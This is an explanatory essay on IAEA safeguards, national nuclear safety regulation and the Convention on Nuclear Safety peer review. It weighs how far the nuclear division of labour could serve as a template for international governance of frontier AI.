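# International Nuclear Safeguards and National Nuclear Safety Regulation as a Template for AI Governance

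## Safety, security and safeguards: the terms and the question

Two separate sets of institutions govern the peaceful use of nuclear energy. International inspectors check that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons, while national regulators work to prevent accidents at plants in their own countries. The inspectors belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation of states founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. Some people now propose the IAEA as a model for governing artificial intelligence. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, cites Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, who told the US Senate in May 2023 that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology. The IAEA has very different powers in inspection and in accident prevention, so how good a precedent it is depends a great deal on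 which of the two one means.

Suppose a cooling pump fails at a power reactor and the fuel starts to overheat. The plant's operator has to bring the reactor under control, because it has the main responsibility for safety. A national regulator set the plant's safety requirements, granted its licence, and can inspect it and enforce the rules. If radioactive material may drift across a border, the government has a treaty duty to warn other countries. But no foreign official can order the operator to replace the pump, and none could have refused the plant its licence.

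Suppose a government with a peaceful nuclear programme secretly takes plutonium from a declared store and sends it to a weapons laboratory. Every reactor in the country runs normally and nobody receives a dose of radiation. The national regulator is little help, because it is part of the same state that gave the order. The IAEA's inspectors are responsible for detecting the removal. Under the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

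### What the three nuclear terms mean

*Nuclear safety* means achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, so as to protect workers, the public and the environment from "undue radiation hazards". This is the IAEA's glossary definition, as set out in a 2010 report by the International Nuclear Safety Group, an expert group that advises the agency. Safety engineers plan for unintended events, such as a reactor overheating. The cause may be an earthquake, a flood, a broken pipe, a loss of electric power or a technician who applies the wrong procedure.

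The same glossary defines *nuclear security* as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts that involve nuclear material, other radioactive substances or the facilities that hold them. The IAEA's *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*, from 2013, is worded slightly more widely, covering "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts", and lets each state add other acts it considers damaging. Under both definitions, intent separates security from safety, and security has to deal with saboteurs who can study a plant's defences and look for a way round them.

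*Nuclear safeguards* are the international measures, run mainly by the IAEA, for verifying that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. The central term is *diversion*, and its exact meaning depends on the agreement between the state and the agency. The most relevant type is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines diversion under such an agreement as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, "or for purposes unknown". Because removal for an unknown purpose counts as diversion, inspectors do not have to find a bomb or even a bomb programme, which makes their task considerably easier.

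Taking plutonium from a declared store is only one way to cheat. A state might also put undeclared uranium into a declared reactor, leave it there until some has turned into plutonium, and take it out. The IAEA calls this *misuse*. Or the state might build a plant and never declare it. Under comprehensive agreements, inspectors therefore also aim to find undeclared production at declared sites and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

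| | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people fear | An accident that releases radiation | Theft, sabotage or another malicious act | Diversion of material to weapons or unknown purposes |
| Where the danger comes from | Nature, faulty equipment, human error | Criminals, terrorists, disloyal staff | The state itself |
| Who answers for it | The operator, under a national regulator | The state, together with its operators | The state, under verification by the IAEA |
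| What outsiders can do | Review and advise | Advise | Inspect, under binding agreements |

### A meltdown that somebody causes on purpose

Some events fit two of these definitions at once. For example, intruders might disable a reactor's cooling system and cause the core to melt. A 2005 amendment to the international convention on protecting nuclear material, reproduced in the UK government's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009), defines sabotage as a deliberate act against a nuclear facility or nuclear material that could directly or indirectly endanger people or the environment through radiation. The attack fits this definition, so keeping the intruders out is a matter of security.

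Once the cooling has stopped, however, the fuel heats up just as it would after a pump failure, and much of the same equipment protects against both accidents and attacks. For example, the IAEA's safety group notes that the containment structure, the heavy shell around a reactor, holds in radioactive material after an accident and also shields the reactor from an assault. The group adds that the acceptable level of risk is presumably the same whether the cause is an accident or an attack. The two definitions therefore separate events by cause, although the consequences are the same. For this reason, many countries see advantages in giving both subjects to a single regulator. Safety and security measures can still conflict. A barrier that delays attackers can also delay an emergency crew, and guards may have to avoid firing toward equipment the reactor needs.

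Safeguards do not apply to the sabotage case, because no material has gone to a weapons programme and the state is the victim rather than the suspect. They are more relevant to theft, since the seals and cameras that inspectors install may help to reveal that a gang has stolen plutonium. But these devices are meant to catch governments, and they may do nothing to stop a thief.

The safety group left safeguards out of its 2010 report, reasoning that at power plants they do not usually interact with safety in the way that security does. This is partly because diversion is mainly a concern at plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, and at stores of material that could be used directly in a weapon. Most power reactors offer less opportunity for it. The nuclear arrangement benefits from this separation, because two institutions can divide the work without much friction when one counts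 material and the other oversees equipment such as pumps and pipes. It is far from obvious that work on AI could be divided so easily.

### How the IAEA got its two roles

US President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. Röhrlich describes the proposal as an effort to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In Röhrlich's account, it was also an attempt to make a risky technology legitimate, draw public attention away from its military side and shape the emerging world order. States approved the agency's Statute in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

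Alongside its general task of promoting atomic energy, the Statute gave the IAEA the roles of running safeguards against military use and setting safety standards to protect health, life and property. On paper in 1957, the two roles were similar. Both applied where the agency itself provided or supervised the material or equipment, and they applied to the rest of a state's nuclear activities only if that state asked. Where the agency supported a project, the same inspectors were supposed to check compliance with the promise not to use it for military purposes and with health and safety measures. The Statute therefore did not establish today's division of labour between international safeguards and national safety regulation.

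The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970, ended that symmetry. According to the IAEA's glossary, Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Safeguards that states had previously requested became an obligation for these parties. The article limits those safeguards to "the exclusive purpose of verification" that the state is keeping its NPT commitments, so inspectors working under it have no mandate to judge whether a reactor is safe. The obligation does not apply to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five states have instead made voluntary agreements under which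 the IAEA selects what to safeguard from a list of facilities that the state provides.

No treaty did the same for safety. When states approved the Statute, there were no international agreements on nuclear safety, and governments generally regarded safety as a national responsibility. Two expert groups that advise the IAEA, one on safety and one on security, wrote in 2023 that this view lasted until the 1986 Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, which spread radioactive material over wide areas and showed that an accident in one country could do serious damage in others.

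Within a year of Chernobyl, states had agreed two conventions, one on giving early notice of a nuclear accident and one on assistance after it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety did not follow until 1994 and took effect in 1996. A further convention, on spent fuel and radioactive waste, dates from 1997. The 1994 convention puts legal duties on states but leaves regulation to national governments. Each state must submit its record to *peer review*, in which other countries examine it and give advice they cannot enforce. States did not create an international inspectorate with the power to shut down a dangerous reactor.

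### The AI terms, and a false friend among them

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building such a system takes a great deal of *compute*, the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI systems. Engineers often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training produces the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model.

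Checks on such systems are of two kinds. *Security verification* means checking from outside that states or developers keep agreed limits on dangerous AI activity. An inspector might look for undeclared compute, prohibited training runs or poorly protected model weights. *Safety assessment* means judging whether a particular AI system, as built and used, is acceptably unlikely to cause serious harm. One such harm is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it in ways they cannot promptly stop.

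The two nuclear cases at the beginning have rough counterparts in AI. A government that declares a data centre for medical research but secretly uses it to train a prohibited model is doing something close to removing plutonium from a store. The term "diversion" can cover moving chips, computing time or models from declared to prohibited use. A company that loses control of its own system is more like the operator with the failed pump, since it may have hidden nothing and broken no agreement.

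The phrase "security verification" can mislead readers who know the nuclear vocabulary, because it sounds like nuclear security but mostly corresponds to nuclear *safeguards*. Nuclear security is mainly a national matter, with no compulsory international inspection. Under the 2005 amendment, in the UK government's text, responsibility for a state's physical protection system "rests entirely with that State". The amendment requires each party to protect its material and facilities against theft and sabotage, pass suitable laws and appoint a competent authority, but allows it to withhold information that would put its security at risk. The IAEA publishes guidance and sends advisory missions, but acknowledges that a number of states have not joined the relevant agreements or have not carried them out effectively, which leaves gaps for terrorists and criminals. A reader who took nuclear security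 as the precedent for security verification would wrongly conclude that the nuclear field offers no model of intrusive international checking.

The correspondence with safeguards is incomplete, though. Checking whether a developer protects its weights against theft is a security task in the nuclear sense, and IAEA safeguards inspectors have no equivalent task. They verify where nuclear material is, while the state is responsible for protecting it. An international AI body that inspected the protection of weights would therefore go further than the nuclear precedent, even if it never examined safety.

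Nuclear specialists have trouble with these words as well. The expert groups that reported to the IAEA in 2023 found that the agency's glossaries define terms differently, which can hamper cooperation between safety and security staff, and recommended a single common glossary. The agency had issued its first attempt at harmonised guidance in 2022, but only as an interim edition because, according to the IAEA's *what is meant by a cliff edge effect?*, usage still differs for several terms, particularly in nuclear security.

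### The question

States that copied the nuclear division of labour would give an international body the right to conduct security verification and leave safety assessment to national regulators, whose only international oversight would be peer review. This arrangement would appeal to governments because they would allow international access only for a limited purpose and would still decide which AI systems are safe enough for their own citizens.

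Röhrlich gives reasons to be careful with the precedent. She reports the common objection that states held most of the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas private industry drives much of AI development. She also disputes the idea that nuclear technology had a clear natural line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons, she writes, centered on disagreements about where that line was, and states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. If she is right, the long survival of the nuclear arrangement is better evidence that governments found it acceptable than that it was the best design, even for nuclear energy.

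An AI version would also depend on its own assumptions. Inspectors would need to be able to verify limits on AI without first judging how dangerous a given system is, and national regulators would need to be competent to make that judgement. Other countries would also have to tolerate leaving accidents to the state where they begin. They continued to do this for reactors after Chernobyl, but they might see it differently if a single AI failure could harm the whole world. The question is whether AI governance should copy the nuclear division of labour.

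## Safeguards: how inspectors check that nuclear material is not diverted

Comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number. As in a financial audit, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and sends them to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself. This can work very well for finding errors in the accounts, but it is much weaker against a state that leaves some of its material out of them. The IAEA learned this in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s and has since added to the system.

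### Significant quantities and timely detection

Paragraph 28 of the model defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors cannot stop a government from taking the material. They can only alert other states, so safeguards are useful to the extent that those states learn of a diversion while they still have time to respond. The IAEA safeguards glossary describes the deterrent effect as "essentially non-quantifiable".

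A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make one nuclear explosive device. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). Because the 25 kg counts only the uranium-235, a state would need about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal components of a weapon.

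| Starting material | One significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

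These times are deliberately short. They assume the state already has the conversion plant, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested every other part of the weapon. They also leave out transport and final assembly.

The agency has used conversion times to decide how often inspectors should check. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By the time of that report, inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stock for five months. The glossary's conversion estimates for fresh highly enriched uranium are shorter than a month, mostly between one and three weeks, so a state that had prepared everything else could finish the metal parts before the next check. The agency describes its timeliness goals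 as performance targets for how often and how thoroughly to verify, and they should not be read as a guarantee that inspectors will detect a diversion before the parts are finished. Spent fuel and low-enriched uranium take much longer to convert, so inspectors can check them less often.

### From the declaration to the inspection

A state must send the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material covered by its safeguards agreement within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency uses this report to create a single inventory, which it updates from later reports. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so the original system did not extend to mines and ore plants. A state may take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, once it has made an arrangement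 with the agency.

The state must also describe each nuclear facility, including its purpose, capacity, layout and the route material takes through it. The agency uses this information to divide the facility into *material balance areas*, zones for which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. If one step of the process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a separate area around it, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out with less need to see what happens inside.

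Operators do most of the daily work. They weigh and analyse material, record each movement and periodically take stock of everything in the area. The state reports inventory changes to the agency within 30 days of the end of each month and must report any unusual loss without delay. The agency makes full use of this national system but must also take its own measurements, because the system belongs to the government it is checking.

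During a routine inspection, the inspectors compare the reports sent to Vienna with the records at the plant. They count items, take samples, check the calibration of instruments and measure some of the material. The model limits their access to the records and to strategic points that the state and the agency have agreed in advance. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although they may make some visits unannounced. Inspection time is also capped, at 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor. The state can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany the rest.

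The model also provides for *special inspections*, which the agency can request when it considers the state's information inadequate. These can extend to other locations only after consultation and with the state's agreement. If it refuses and the matter is urgent, the Board of Governors can call on the state to act.

In the text, safety is mainly a restriction on the inspectors. They must follow the plant's health and safety procedures and avoid affecting its safe operation. They may not operate equipment or give orders to staff, so an inspector who wants a container moved has to ask the operator to do it. Safeguards are easy to keep separate from safety here because inspectors mainly need to establish how much material there is and where, and the amount can be measured in kilograms.

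### How much plutonium could go missing unnoticed

After each stocktaking, the operator and the agency calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

If an area begins with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, the books show 110 kg. If the operator then measures 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. This figure is negative when the operator measures more than the books show.

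At an ordinary power reactor the result should be zero, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that people can count. Any other result calls for an investigation. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and extracts the plutonium, is much harder to check. The plutonium is in liquids and powders, some of it sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement has an error, so the records almost never balance exactly, even when nobody has taken anything. Inspectors must decide whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain.

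The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% in accounting for plutonium at reprocessing plants, a value it set in the 1970s from operating experience. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and checks its records against measured stock once a year, one standard deviation is about 80 kg. If no plutonium is missing and the errors are normally distributed, the difference between the records and the measurements will be less than 80 kg in about two years out of three.

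Inspectors raise the alarm when the measured loss exceeds a threshold. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years without theft, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A state that stole exactly 132 kg would have an even chance of escaping detection, because measurement errors are as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it. For a 95% chance of detection, the theft has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, so the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

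One significant quantity, 8 kg, is a tenth of a standard deviation, so diverting it would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold, but they would then accuse honest operators more often. The glossary gives 1%, rather than 5%, as an example of an acceptable false-alarm rate. At that rate, the smallest loss inspectors could detect with 95% probability rises to about 318 kg, or 40 significant quantities.

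Most of the difficulty comes from the plant's very large size. At a plant that handled 80 kg a year with the same percentage error, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 2.6 kg. Accounting that is precise enough for a laboratory can therefore be far too imprecise for an industrial plant that uses the same instruments. Accounting also depends on nuclear material being a physical substance that stays in the accounts until someone moves it or a known process changes it. Any AI inspectorate would need to find a quantity that behaves similarly.

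A state could exploit the measurement error by removing plutonium and letting the accounts show the loss, hoping that inspectors would attribute it to the instruments. Specialists call this diversion into material unaccounted for. Alternatively, the state could leave the accounts unchanged, as though the plutonium were still in its containers. The accounts would then balance, and inspectors could discover the removal only by measuring the containers.

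They usually cannot measure all of them, so they take a random sample. The glossary gives a formula for the number of items to check:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *d* is the number of items the state would have to empty to obtain that amount. If a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty four to obtain 8 kg. Inspectors would need to check 53 containers for a 95% chance of choosing at least one of those four, or 16 for a 50% chance.

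The formula assumes that the measurements are reliable. That is reasonable for an empty container, but the state might instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 containers. Every container in the sample would then be short by only 4%, which a crude instrument might not detect. Inspectors therefore divide the sample among several methods, some suited to finding missing containers and others to finding small shortfalls.

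### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

One remedy for the large plant is to take stock of its material every month. About 667 kg would pass through between stocktakings, so an uncertainty of 1% would be 6.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg, or just under three significant quantities. They would also learn of the loss within weeks rather than up to a year later. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because material left in the equipment adds further error and is difficult to measure while the plant is running.

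Monthly balances also increase the chance of a false alarm. With twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant that has diverted nothing has a 46% chance of at least one. Monthly balances are also less effective against a state that takes a few kilograms each month and stays below every monthly threshold. Inspectors can add the twelve results together, but how much this helps depends on whether the measurement errors are independent from month to month. If they were completely independent, they would partly cancel, and inspectors could reliably detect a total loss of about 76 kg over the year. If they all came from one badly calibrated instrument, they would not cancel, and the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would still be 264 kg.

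Seals and cameras show whether anyone could have moved the material since the last measurement. If inspectors measure a container, seal it and later find the seal intact, they can still rely on the original measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Some seals are wire loops with unique markings. Others have a fibre-optic loop and a battery-powered circuit that records each opening. Cameras watch storage areas, and radiation detectors at gateways can register material as it passes. At reactors that refuel while running, detectors count the bundles of spent fuel as they leave the core. If the state agrees, this equipment can send its data to the IAEA remotely.

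In the example, a state that wanted 8 kg of plutonium could probably hide the loss in the annual accounts. It would still have to get the material past the detectors and cameras or defeat them without leaving signs of tampering. The figure of 264 kg therefore applies to accounting alone and is a poor guide to the system as a whole. The combined chance of detection is much harder to calculate.

Seals and cameras also depend on the accounts. A broken seal does not prove that material was removed, since a worker may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. To find out whether any material is missing, inspectors have to measure it again. INFCIRC/153 therefore treats accounting as the measure of "fundamental importance" and seals and cameras as complements to it.

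### What the agency can conclude

The only technical result that paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153 requires is a statement by the agency, for each material balance area, of how much material was unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. The agency also tells the state the results of its inspections and the conclusions it has drawn from them.

Under paragraph 19, the Board of Governors may report a state to the Security Council without proof of a diversion, if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A government therefore gains no legal protection by burning its records or keeping inspectors out. This rule is probably as important as any of the instruments, because a determined state could often prevent inspectors from obtaining proof. The Board must still consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state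 every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access than the agreement did. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with plants that the government had never declared. Part of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. The declared material had given inspectors little hint of the programme.

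In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors did notice that something was wrong. The country's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Samples from the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon pointed to several operations over a longer period, so the country had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted. US satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste that might have settled the question. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

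In Iraq the agency lacked information about places the state had not declared, while in North Korea it had the information but could not get access to the sites. In both cases, the agreements already required inspectors to cover undeclared material anywhere in the country, but the inspectors' tools were designed mostly for what the state had declared. In March 1995 the Board reiterated that the system should verify both the "correctness and completeness" of declarations (IAEA, 2013).

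The agency could make some changes under the existing agreements, such as asking for design information sooner. Under the original rule, a state normally had to supply it no later than 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, by which time a plant could be almost complete. The revised rule, which the IAEA report on Iran describes, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Other changes needed new legal authority.

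### The Additional Protocol

The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state concludes it in addition to its original safeguards agreement, and it gives inspectors more information, more access and better ways to find traces of past nuclear work.

States with a protocol must declare much more of their nuclear industry. The IAEA glossary lists uranium mines, plants that concentrate ore, certain wastes, and research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle. States must also report exports of specified equipment and of materials such as heavy water and very pure graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium may need heavy water, so a shipment to a country with no declared use for it would raise questions. Inspectors can compare the declarations with one another and with other information, so a state that wants to keep a plant secret has to hide its suppliers and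 research as well as its uranium.

The protocol also gives inspectors *complementary access*, which lets them visit places beyond the strategic points of a routine inspection. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but it can be as short as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. This deals directly with the problem at Tuwaitha. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the access extends to undeclared locations, and the agency gains authority to investigate inconsistencies in a state's declarations. Inspectors still have no right to search the country at will, and a state can refuse entry in practice, as North Korea did, although the refusal then becomes evidence.

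Environmental sampling makes it harder to hide undeclared activity with a quick clean-up. An inspector wipes a surface with a very clean cloth, and laboratories examine the particles it picks up, some of them about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show how highly enriched its uranium is. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5% and a particle is enriched to 60%, the state has to explain the discrepancy.

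The technique is so sensitive that contamination is a problem. Inspectors therefore usually work in pairs, with only one of them touching the cloth, and may first take samples from their own hands and clothing. Even an uncontaminated sample shows only that a particle was present, and inspectors may need other evidence to work out how it got there. The protocol also allows sampling over wide areas, but the agency cannot seek access for it until the Board has approved the method and procedures.

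With both agreements in force, the agency can try to reach what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It can reach this conclusion only if it finds no signs of diversion, misuse or undeclared material or activities. The conclusion's reliability therefore depends on how well the agency has searched, and the agency does not claim to provide absolute assurance.

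The agency used to prescribe much the same checks for every facility of a given type. It now plans inspections by working out the routes by which a particular state could obtain material for a weapon. For example, a state could take declared spent fuel, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors then concentrate on the most important steps in these routes. The agency considers what the state could do technically, not what it intends. A state that has received the broader conclusion may face fewer checks at some of its declared sites, which gives governments a practical reason to accept the protocol.

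### How far the system reaches

On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA. During 2024, inspectors carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to the IAEA (2025). Inspectors averaged a little over two activities per facility, so the system relies heavily on records, seals and unattended instruments between visits, and on directing inspectors to the most sensitive plants.

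The conclusions vary widely in strength. Energy Jobline (2025), a trade outlet, reported that for 61 states the agency could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. Another 31 states had no Additional Protocol in force and received the same limited conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan applied only to the specific items under safeguards. For the five recognised weapon states, it covered only facilities the IAEA had selected. Subtracting these groups from the 175 leaves 75 states with the broader conclusion, well under half of the states where the agency applied safeguards.

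Some states received no conclusion. The IAEA no longer draws one for countries that still have the original small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the normal procedures for states with little or no nuclear material. Three non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024. The agency has been unable to apply any safeguards in North Korea since April 2009, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). It monitors the country's nuclear sites through satellite images and public information.

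## Nuclear safety: national regulators and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

A country's nuclear regulator decides whether a power reactor should be running. IAEA inspectors who visit the reactor to count its fuel have no say in that decision. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, other countries can only comment on the regulator's work, at meetings held every three years. The European Union has gone further, with safety rules that a court can enforce against its member states.

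### Who decides whether a reactor may run

Licensing works in much the same way in most countries with nuclear power. The company that wants to run a reactor prepares a safety analysis, which sets out what could go wrong and how the plant would respond. The regulator examines this analysis before allowing construction. Once the plant is built, the company tests it to show that it matches the design. The regulator then grants an operating licence with limits on, for example, temperature and pressure, and its inspectors check that the operator keeps to them. If the operator does not, the regulator can demand changes, suspend the licence or revoke it.

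The company keeps the main responsibility for safety because its staff control the reactor hour by hour, while the regulator sees only part of what they do. The regulator's approval therefore does not excuse a company that runs its plant badly.

All this takes a lot of people. Sweden has six operating reactors, and its Radiation Safety Authority had 394 employees at the end of 2025, up from 315 two years earlier, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026). Some of them work on waste and other uses of radiation, but a country starting from nothing would need years to train a comparable staff.

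### What the Convention requires

The treaty text, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants, together with the storage and waste facilities on their sites. Research reactors and military reactors fall outside it. Three articles turn the usual national arrangement into a legal duty:

- Article 7 requires a legal framework with safety rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement. The state must prohibit anyone from operating a plant without a licence.
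- Article 8 requires a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The state must keep the regulator's work effectively separate from that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.
- Article 9 requires the state to ensure that the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety and lives up to it.

The Convention's preamble describes its obligations as fundamental principles rather than detailed standards. What they require depends largely on words such as "adequate" and "effective", which each state interprets for itself. The parties had held four review meetings by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japan was a party, yet its nuclear regulator was an agency of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan set up a more independent regulator only in 2012, after three of its reactors had melted down.

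Article 6 comes closest to a rule for closing dangerous reactors. A state must review its existing plants and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to standard, it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. In timing the shutdown, it may consider its energy supply and the social, environmental and economic effects. The state makes these judgments itself, so a government that depends on an old reactor for electricity could probably keep it running for years without clearly breaking the article. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported when the Convention opened for signature that negotiators had removed any provisions that would have given the IAEA real power to inspect or close substandard reactors.

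Neighbouring countries have somewhat more specific rights. Under Article 17, a state that plans a new plant must consult neighbours that an accident would be likely to affect and, on request, give them the information they need to make their own assessment. Article 16 also requires the state to give them information for emergency planning. A neighbour that concludes the plant is too dangerous can object but cannot veto it.

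### One national report, from submission to verdict

Under Article 5, each party must write a report on how it has carried out its obligations. The parties review one another's reports at meetings held under Article 20. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), parties submit their reports seven and a half months before the meeting, send written questions at least four months before, and answer them at least one month before. For the April 2026 meeting, Sweden's report was due on 1 September 2025.

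The national report is a self-assessment, and the guidelines encourage regulators to involve the companies they regulate. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Reviewers therefore start from the country's own account. Unlike safeguards inspectors, they do not visit its plants to check the account against their own measurements.

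Other parties read the Swedish report and posted questions on a restricted database. Sweden delivered 127 answers on time and asked other countries 99 questions. The discussion then moved to a country group, one of seven in 2026. The organisers rank countries by number of reactors and spread them across the groups, partly by drawing lots, so that each group has a mix of large, small and non-nuclear countries. Sweden's group had 14 members, including Russia, Hungary, the Netherlands and Austria.

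A rapporteur, who cannot come from a country in the group, drafts a review before the meeting. The country under review gives a presentation and answers more questions, and the group settles the final text by consensus. Because the country is a member of the group, it can in principle hold up a finding it dislikes. The text may include a *Challenge*, which is either a difficult task for the country or a weakness it needs to remedy. It may also include a *Suggestion*, which is an action to improve how the country carries out the Convention.

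At the previous meeting, in 2023, Sweden had received a Challenge to build up nuclear expertise at both the regulator and the companies it regulates. In 2026 the group closed this Challenge for the regulator, noting the increase in staff. It then set a new one, to find enough people to license new reactors while supervising the existing ones. This shows how the process can keep attention on a problem over several years.

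It is much harder to say how far the review caused the improvement. The Swedish government wanted new nuclear capacity equal to two large reactors by 2035 and ten by 2045, which would have required a bigger regulator anyway. A separate IAEA mission had criticised the staff shortage in 2022. The peer review may have helped the regulator argue for money, but it was one of several pressures to expand.

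The group also concluded that Sweden had complied with three articles of the Convention, since it had submitted its report, attended the meeting, given its presentation and answered questions. The group discussed Swedish nuclear safety at length but did not certify that any reactor was safe. States that copied this kind of review for AI could compare their regulators' methods and staffing, but would gain little assurance that any particular model was safe.

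Finally, the parties adopt a public summary report by consensus, as Article 25 requires. It lists which countries submitted reports and took part, but the guidelines keep individual countries anonymous on matters of safety.

### What a country risks by ignoring the advice

The legal risk is close to zero. *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by staff of the Canadian regulator, CNSC, states that the Convention has "no inherent enforcement mechanism". An unresolved Challenge stays open, and the other parties ask about it again at the next meeting. Canada arrived in 2026 with four old Challenges, and its group closed two of them. The other two, on guidance for nuclear emergencies and on the timetable for environmental assessments, will come up again in April 2029 along with a new one.

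If one state believes that another is violating the Convention, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting of the parties, but it does not provide for arbitration or a court. The parties also have no equivalent of the IAEA Board's power to report a state to the Security Council. Any state can leave the Convention on a year's notice.

The remaining pressure on states is embarrassment, which Article 27 limits by making the debates confidential. States may also withhold information to protect national security or commercial secrets. The IAEA publishes each national report within 90 days of the meeting unless the country objects. A government can also release the review it received, as Sweden's regulator did, but has a reason not to if the review is bad. Confidentiality may make officials more willing to admit problems to each other, but it also makes it harder for citizens to press their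 government to fix them.

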